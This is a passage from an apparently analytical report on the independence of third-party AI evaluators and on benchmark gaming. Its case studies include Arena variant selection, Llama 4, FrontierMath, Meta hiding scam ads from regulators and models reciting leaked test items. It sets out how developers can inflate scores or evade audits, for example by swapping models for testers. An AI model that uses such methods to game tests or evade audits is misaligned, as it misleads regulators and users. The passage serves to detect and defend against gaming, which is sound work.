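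Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but does not bar that company's rivals from doing so. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still held a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

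These are real gaps, though Bak-Coleman overstates them in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". The standard also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and the evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures. But a general duty leaves the evaluator to decide which conflicts are relevant. A question about job offers and jobs held in the last four years would take almost no effort to add.

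Disclosure does not remove the pressure on evaluators, so some reformers want to change who pays them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body. An evaluator would then have less to fear from offending one company, but might still hesitate to offend all of them, particularly if their industry body decided who got the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to handle accreditation, funding and independence. That looks better to the extent that someone other than the companies runs it.

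### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody has tried a common pool for AI evaluators in a controlled way, but economists have tried one for pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system:

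- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

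The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checking would achieve alone. The closest parallel with AI is the developer's power over its evaluators. A developer chooses them, as the factories chose their auditors, and can decide not to invite one back. But the Gujarat auditors depended on the factories for fees, whereas the leading AI evaluators depend on developers for access. A central pool for paying evaluators would not address METR's main conflict of interest, since METR takes no fees. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluator and guarantee its access.

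AI models are also harder to measure than factory emissions. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, but two competent teams can get different scores from one AI model because they prompt it or treat cheating differently. Evaluators are also scarce, and a lottery among the two or three that know biology would not change much. More accurate readings probably led to cleaner plants because the factories answered to a regulator that could punish them, whereas most AI evaluators report to the developer and the public.

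The Gujarat auditors were mostly falsifying readings, and there is no evidence of anything similar among AI evaluators. So the experiment suggests that the reform would help in AI, but gives little indication of how much. Back-checking would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, with the same settings, and publish any difference.

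### Publication, redaction and legal protection

If an outside evaluator cannot publish its findings, the public sees only the developer's summary. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, to stop others from taking its findings out of context. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides understood informally that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

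METR still called the evaluation an excellent step forward, which seems fair, since a limited report is better than none. But readers cannot see any reports that a company blocked. If every report published under such terms is fairly favourable, the models may be good, or companies may have blocked the unfavourable reports.

Readers can judge redactions, the passages removed before publication, more easily when the evaluator comments on them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It examined all five redactions and Anthropic's reason for each, and found that publishing the passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. It also found that one passage Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

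The November 2026 assessment was more troubling. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company's redactions limited how much detail METR could give, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive weighed.

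The AI Evaluator Forum wants redactions to be temporary and made only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Testers who work without a contract need legal protection even more, because probing a product for faults can break its terms of use. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop called for a "safe harbour", meaning protection for people who test in good faith. Software security already has such protections. Without them, testers drop the work or keep quiet, so the damage never appears in a report.

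### What developers stand to lose

Some of the developers' objections are valid. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest category of hacking ability, and it tightened network access, encryption and monitoring around the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also give outside testers guidance and security measures. Sending a version without safeguards to a small nonprofit such as METR undoes some of that protection. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure systematically, though METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

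METR's precautions are a reasonable model for other evaluators. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks, and training in which new staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. METR runs security tests and audits at least once a year and gets ongoing feedback from outside experts. For the most dangerous model versions, testing on the developer's premises is even safer, although it lets the company watch the testers.

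To protect its trade secrets, the company needs a short review before publication, with a deadline and a fixed list of reasons for removing text. Without these limits, it would eventually remove embarrassing findings by calling them "sensitive."

Staff time is a smaller problem. Engineers have to prepare special versions of the model, write set-up guides and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Standard terms help because lawyers don't have to start again for every model. Reusing earlier work also helps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had already used for its Frontier Risk Report.

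Legal exposure is the hardest to remove, because a frank report can help someone sue. A contract can settle who owns the drafts and who may see them, but it cannot guarantee that a court will never ask for them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and under voluntary arrangements each company decides what is appropriate.

### A checklist for reading an outside report

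- **Version.** Did the testers have a version without safeguards as well as the public one? Did the company change the model afterwards?
- **Reasoning.** Could they read how the model reached its answers, and did they look for cheating?
- **Time.** How many working days did they get, how many had the company promised, and how many did they think necessary?
- **Scope.** Who chose the tests, and what did the evaluator drop?
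- **Money.** Who paid, and could the result affect the payment?
- **Other business.** Does the evaluator sell anything to the company or on its behalf, or depend on it for free use of models or for future access?
- **People.** Have any of the testers recently worked for the company or a competitor, discussed a job there, or held shares? Do they have close relatives or friends on its staff?
- **Approval.** Could the company have blocked the report or altered its conclusions, whether or not it did?
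- **Redactions.** Does the evaluator say what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions?
- **Wording.** "We found no sign of this skill in four days" is a finding. "The model lacks this skill" needs much more evidence.
- **Original.** If the result appears in the company's system card, has the evaluator published its own account, and do the two agree?

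## Checking whether a known test has been gamed

An outside evaluator with plenty of time, full access and no conflicts of interest can still learn little if the model has already seen the test. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that known questions and scoring methods inflate AI scores, sometimes by a lot. It shows much less about intent, because outsiders can't tell accidental contamination from cheating.

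### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. It gives each model *i* a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

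$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Developers cannot learn all the questions beforehand, because visitors keep writing new ones. But they do know the scoring method, which rewards whatever visitors like.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025 they also collected contests from the site and worked out which companies had submitted the unnamed models. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. A company could publish the score of the variant it liked best and keep the others secret.

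This inflates scores even if no variant is better than another. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and the site measures each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Some variants will be lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of *n* scores will exceed the true value on average by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

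where σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ is the share of the curve below *x*. For 27 variants the integral is about 2.0, so the best score is about 20 points too high. Two variants give an average excess of about 6 points, three about 8, ten about 15 and fifty about 22.

Most of the advantage therefore comes from the first few tries. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit such as three variants at a time, which would reduce this advantage but not remove it. They also want the site to publish every score permanently, so that readers could see how many tries it took to get the best one.

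An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them work, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the variants.

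Arena disputed much of the paper. It objected that the simulated gain from private testing, 100 points or more, depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, and the paper also gives inconsistent figures, with ten variants adding about 100 points in one place and twenty adding about 50 in another. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points by the formula above. Both sides therefore accept that the effect exists but disagree about its size.

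Arena also argued that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do shrink it, because the winning variant's luck doesn't carry over to them. If a variant scores 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, its combined score will be only about 7 points too high. But a company can advertise the score on launch day, before the new votes come in.

Arena's other defence was that any developer may test variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is partly right. If the variants' true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will appear about 28 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. A reader who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much of it is luck. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena for skipping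 over the fact that companies could submit dozens of models and hide all but the winner.

Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's (2025) policy, updated that September, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. This helps ensure that people can use the models listed, but it does not reveal how many others a company tried.

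### Training for the voters

Developers whose models appear on Arena also receive visitors' questions and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. To measure how much such data helps, they trained a small Cohere model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using an AI model as the judge.

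The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. The paper's headline claim of gains of "up to 112%" refers to the increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over to that test.

Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may weaken once a developer trains for the test, as Goodhart's law predicts. The model may also have become better at chatting, which MMLU does not measure, so the flat MMLU scores don't settle that question. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can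 greatly raise a score by training on conversations in the right style, without making its model more knowledgeable.

New questions were also partly predictable, because 7.3% of the questions that visitors asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### What the record shows in three disputed cases

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. That version ranked second. The different version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised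 to please human voters.

That much is documented, and it counts as gaming whatever Meta intended, because the advertised score came from a model that customers did not get. The fall from second to 32nd overstates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score.

Other claims about Llama 4 are inferences:

- **Meta trained on test questions.** Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this, and the published contests show a chatty style, not memorised answers.
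- **The experimental version was the best of the 27 variants.** This is plausible, but Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores.
- **Meta manipulated its benchmark results more widely.** Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports him as saying that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, so he may not have seen it first-hand.

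The second case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 model scored just over 25% on it in a demonstration at the end of 2024, when other models scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising that set and would give OpenAI the problems but not the solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it.

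Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list the case under gaming and write that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes further than the record, which shows that OpenAI had the opportunity to game the test and that the public learned of this late, but not that OpenAI used the problems to improve o3.

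A company that promises not to train on the problems could still use them in other ways. Singh and colleagues point out, about Arena's data, that a company can use test questions to decide which kinds of training data to favour, or to generate similar examples. Even the 50 reserved problems would give only partial protection, since OpenAI's staff could in principle solve them.

The third case comes from social media rather than AI testing, and shows a company preparing for a regulator whose method it had worked out. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) carries the full text of a Reuters report based on internal Meta documents. Japanese regulators were checking for scam advertisements by searching Meta's public Ad Library. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most in the library,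 ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. The documents describe the aim as making bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

Meta denied that this was misleading. Its spokesman said the company also removed the ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer scam ads overall. Reuters confirms that staff deleted the ads in both places and that Meta ran a wider enforcement campaign at the same time. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot et al., 2026) nevertheless describes the searches as a substitute for systematic filtering that let Meta avoid a crackdown. Japan did not impose the rules that Meta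 feared, but its ministry would not comment, so the link between the deletions and that outcome is an inference. The documents do establish that the regulators' searches stopped being a fair sample, because the results for terms Meta had already cleaned up were little guide to the ads under other terms.

### How much of a test must leak

Many benchmarks combine dozens of smaller datasets, so a developer could cheat on some of them and still rank honestly on the rest. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They used real scores from two leaderboards and took each model in turn as the cheat. The answer depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the results:

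| Leaderboard | Average score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects (28%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks (54%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

The figures are medians, so half of the models would need fewer datasets. A model's win rate on a task is the share of rival models it beats. Average win rates are harder to exploit than average scores, probably because the leading model beats nearly every rival on nearly every task, and a challenger has to do the same. With average scores, a few perfect results can make up for mediocre ones elsewhere.

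The calculation assumes that training on a dataset raises the model to the top score on that dataset and changes nothing else, and that every dataset costs the same to train on. These assumptions fit a developer that chooses which datasets to train on. They matter less if a whole benchmark gets into the training data at once, which does happen.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four Chinese base models. A base model is trained only to continue text, and developers train it further to make an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the prompt. One output reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". The researchers counted a question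 as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
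| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The recitations are about the most direct evidence of contamination available without seeing the training data, but the adjusted scores exaggerate how much contamination helped, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE scored 91.2% and recited 80.1% of the questions. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. So either it was already good at this kind of mathematics, or it had also trained on questions that it did not recite.

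The same researchers repeated two earlier studies of finished AI agents. One compared agents' scores on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. With four attempts per original task and two per changed task, chance could explain a few points of each drop but not all of it.

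The other study looked for rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden grading code. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although they appear nowhere in the task. An automatic judge found possible cases like this on 14.3% of tasks when K3.1 Pro was working normally, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

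A model trained on enough text could guess a soprano's usual range, so a single example proves little. The original study found stronger evidence when its researchers edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules and K3.1 still followed the old rule.

Older assistants show a smaller average gap. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 MMLU questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to refer to things indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The questions covered six subjects, so each had only about 17, too few for much confidence in the larger figure. The indirect questions may also simply be harder.

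### Five checks, and a sixth for swapped models

An evaluator who suspects that a score is inflated can work through several checks, since each one covers something that the others miss.

The first method is to write **fresh equivalent questions** in the same way as the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that has memorised the public questions will do worse on the new ones. However, a model trained on the test's format will do well on both, so a small gap does not rule out gaming. New questions are also expensive to write and difficult to make exactly as hard as the old ones.

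**Rewording questions** takes less work. A paraphrase catches a model that recognises the wording, but not one that has learned the underlying problem and its solution. It is better to change a detail that changes the right answer, as the modified DeepSWE tasks do, because a model that repeats the old solution will then be wrong.

**Questions written after the training cutoff**, the date of the newest text in the model's training data, cannot have been in that data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recent questions for this reason, according to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026). The evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's stated cutoff, and the developer may have trained the model further since that date. A new question can also repeat an old idea, as when a programming contest reuses a familiar puzzle.

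**A search of the training data** can show that the test leaked into it, which a gap in scores can only suggest. Usually only the developer can run this search, so an outsider needs an auditor's access to the data or a trustworthy account of the search. Searching for matching words misses translations and paraphrases, and *Uncheatable Eval* warns that word matching alone is not enough. Finding no matches is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

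An evaluator without the training data can test what the model remembers by letting it continue text from the test, as the benchleaking researchers did, or by removing part of a question, such as an answer option, and asking the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used the second method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They still restored some parts of questions they could not have seen, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so the evaluator needs new questions as a baseline. Exact matching can also raise false alarms. All four base models appeared to have leaked 13–14% of WinoGrande, a language test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, because one sentence of a pair gives away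 most of the other.

**Other tests of the same skill** can show when a developer has trained a model to suit one test's style, which fresh questions in that style would miss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a version of this check that compares benchmarks to look for score increases after a benchmark's release that suggest contamination. The comparison fails if developers have gamed the other tests as well. It can also mislead when two tests with similar names measure different things, as a chat leaderboard and a knowledge test do.

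None of these checks would catch a company that gives the tester a different model from the one its customers use, as in the Llama 4 case. For that, the evaluator can ask some of the same questions again through an ordinary customer account. Godinot and colleagues work out the odds for an audit of whether a model treats two groups of people equally. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, a company needs to change only two answers to hide a one-point difference in treatment. If it changes *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor secretly rechecks *k* of them, the chance of catching it is about

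$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

Rechecking 20 answers would catch at least one change about 10% of the time if two answers had been changed, and about 88% of the time if 40 had. The calculation assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots' answers can vary, so the evaluator has to ask each question several times and compare how often the answers are right.

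### Innocent reasons for a gap

The new questions may simply be harder. To allow for this, the evaluator can give both sets to a second model that cannot have trained on the public questions, for example because it is older than they are. If *P* is a model's score on the public questions and *F* its score on the fresh ones, the part of the suspect model's gap that difficulty doesn't explain is roughly

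$$(P_{\text{suspect}} - F_{\text{suspect}}) - (P_{\text{control}} - F_{\text{control}}).$$

Suppose the suspect model falls from 84% to 68% and the control model from 60% to 50%. The new questions lowered the control's score by 10 points, so only 6 of the 16 points the suspect lost need another explanation.

The DeepSWE comparison has no such control. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could mean that the changed tasks are harder for every model or that both companies trained too closely on the originals. The earlier study found that requiring lowercase file names, among other changes, lowered scores. Such requirements hardly make a task harder, so the second explanation seems more likely. Running a model older than DeepSWE on both sets would help settle this.

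The control works best when the two models score about the same on the public questions. A 10-point fall from 95% to 85% triples a model's errors, while a 10-point fall from 55% to 45% increases them by less than a quarter.

Differences in marking rules can also create a gap between scores on public and fresh questions. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index, though the model itself had not changed. An evaluator who marks the fresh questions more strictly than the developer marked the public ones could mistake the resulting gap for gaming, so the same grader should mark both sets.

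Chance matters most when someone picks a model because its score is surprisingly high. Such a score probably includes some luck, so it will tend to fall on any second test, even one with the same questions. The evaluator can measure this drop by rerunning the public test before giving the fresh one, then comparing the fresh score with the second public score.

*Uncheatable Eval* notes that contamination does not affect every model equally and need not reorder a leaderboard, but ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that it sometimes does. If two models' scores are both ten points too high, a buyer can still choose between them, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark may pass a model that should fail.

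## Designing test questions that are hard to game

Once an evaluator has shown that a score is inflated, someone has to replace the test. It takes less work to design the test so that a developer gains little by preparing for it. Evaluators can do this in several ways and combine most of them, though each has a drawback and a known way of failing.

### Private test sets

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that base models recited most of a public coding test. This is a strong argument for keeping test questions secret, because nobody can train a model on questions they do not have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Withholding only the answers protects less, because a developer can often work them out.

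But commercial models run on the developer's computers, so an evaluator who tests one through the developer's API sends the developer every question in plain text. After that first use, a private question set is no longer fully private. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even a company that has promised not to keep the questions might accidentally use them in later training.

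ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, sorts its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks go to commercial models through their APIs, after the companies have agreed to retain no data. ARC Prize calls these tasks "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which it uses to decide a competition.

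ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the difference between models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chance to train on the public ones, so if the difference shrinks over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The difference would also shrink if models had learned to solve the puzzles. ARC Prize limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce the tasks' exposure, and does not let companies use its tests as a development tool.

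MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, seems to take more risk with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. It keeps the official prompts private so that companies cannot train on them. But MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses a random sample of about half the full prompt set, while the official test uses the complete set. If the two overlap, as this implies, companies can log about half the official prompts in advance. A company that fixed only the failures it saw on the practice test could cut its official failure rate by about half without making its model safer on any other request.

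### Testing inside a sealed computer

The evaluator and the developer can also put the questions and the model on a machine that neither can look into. Google DeepMind tried this in 2026, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that it removes the old choice between handing over the questions and handing over the model.

The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the cloud provider cannot read. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side checks before sending anything in. It runs only code that both sides have approved. Google sent in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, sent in AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, then decrypted and marked the answers itself.

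The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Standard contracts could reduce that effort.

AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got an identical copy. The fingerprint also does not prove that the weights Google sent in are the ones its customers use, so an evaluator would still want to repeat some other questions through an ordinary account. The pilot ran a small model on a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many.

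Even so, this is the most promising answer to the API problem, because it replaces a promise not to look at the questions with a technical barrier to seeing them. It would be more convincing if the enclave ran on the servers of a company that did not own the model.

### Replacing questions regularly

An evaluator can write more questions than it needs and use the spares to replace old ones that stop being useful, but few do. MLCommons (2026) cites BenchRisk, an independent framework for judging benchmarks, which rated 26 of them on how long they were likely to stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100. AILuminate, which has reserve prompts, scored 75.

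MLCommons plans to retire a prompt when the data show that it has stopped telling models apart, without waiting for a set date. It borrows the method from item response theory, the statistics behind exams such as the SAT, the American college admission test. In a common version of the theory, a test-taker with skill θ gets a question right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

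where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. If a question leaks, weak models start to get it right nearly as often as strong ones, and the estimate of *a* falls towards zero. The estimate may also fall for other reasons, such as a question becoming too easy for every model, but the evaluator should retire the question in that case too.

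Maintaining the prompt set takes a lot of work. Each new prompt needs a writer, a reviewer and a record of where it came from, and the whole set has to stay balanced across AILuminate's 12 hazard categories. MLCommons is opening the writing to volunteers and members of the public, which should make the prompts more varied but also means that more people will have seen prompts currently in use.

New questions do not help if the company can recognise the tester. Thousands of hazardous requests would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges approved channels for sending them. A dishonest company could connect such a channel to a more cautious model.

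Replacing test questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly every year, and difficulty varies between versions and between the sets of tasks within a version. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize verifies a submission, it therefore accepts differences between the public and semi-private scores of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. To track progress across versions, evaluators have to run some of the same models on both the old and new versions.

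### Generating questions at random

An evaluator can have a computer generate new questions for each test by filling in a template with new numbers, names or arrangements, so a log of last month's test contains none of this month's questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss this approach in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

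A developer can still learn the template and train a model on it. Suppose every question asks when a leaking tank will be empty, with different volumes and rates. A model trained on thousands of these questions will score perfectly but may fail when the same calculation is about a burning candle. Templates work better when they cover the whole skill. If the skill is multiplying large numbers, training on random multiplications teaches that skill, so it doesn't undermine the test.

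A computer that generates test questions must be able to work out the right answers, so this method suits mathematics, code and puzzles better than medical advice. Scores also depend on which questions are drawn. If a model gets 70% of such questions right on average, its score on a 100-question test will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the evaluator should use a long test or give every model the same questions.

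Economists have found other benefits in uncertainty. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the worker's tasks. The worker responds by spreading effort over all of them. Random weighting beats the best scheme that fully discloses its weights in advance if the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which tasks come easily.

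AI companies may not mind that luck affects scores on randomly chosen questions, because a company that can take the test many times and publish its best result benefits from that luck. Tests with random questions therefore need a rule that every attempt counts.

### Publishing the subject but not the questions

Truong and colleagues separate a test's content, meaning its questions, answers and scoring rules, from its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They want evaluators to keep the content private and publish the design. They compare five tests, none of which fully does both:

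| Test | What stays secret | What outsiders can examine | Weak point for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Detailed specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | It relies partly on pupils' limited memory, and a company's logs have no such limit |
| NIST's face recognition tests | The test images, often even after the test | Procedures, error rates, and analyses by race, age and sex | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
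| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Questions and thresholds | Broad subject areas and methods | Scale AI also prepares training data for clients, which may resemble the test |
| Chatbot Arena | Nothing permanently, but visitors' next questions are hard to predict | Votes and the scoring formula | Companies can aim at the formula and withhold poor results |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Very little, apart from some medical items | Questions, models' answers and scoring code | Anyone can train on the questions |

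AILuminate follows a similar principle. MLCommons publishes its hazard categories and its guidelines for what counts as a violation, but not the official prompts. A company can then prepare by making its model handle, say, questions about self-harm properly, which is what the test is for.

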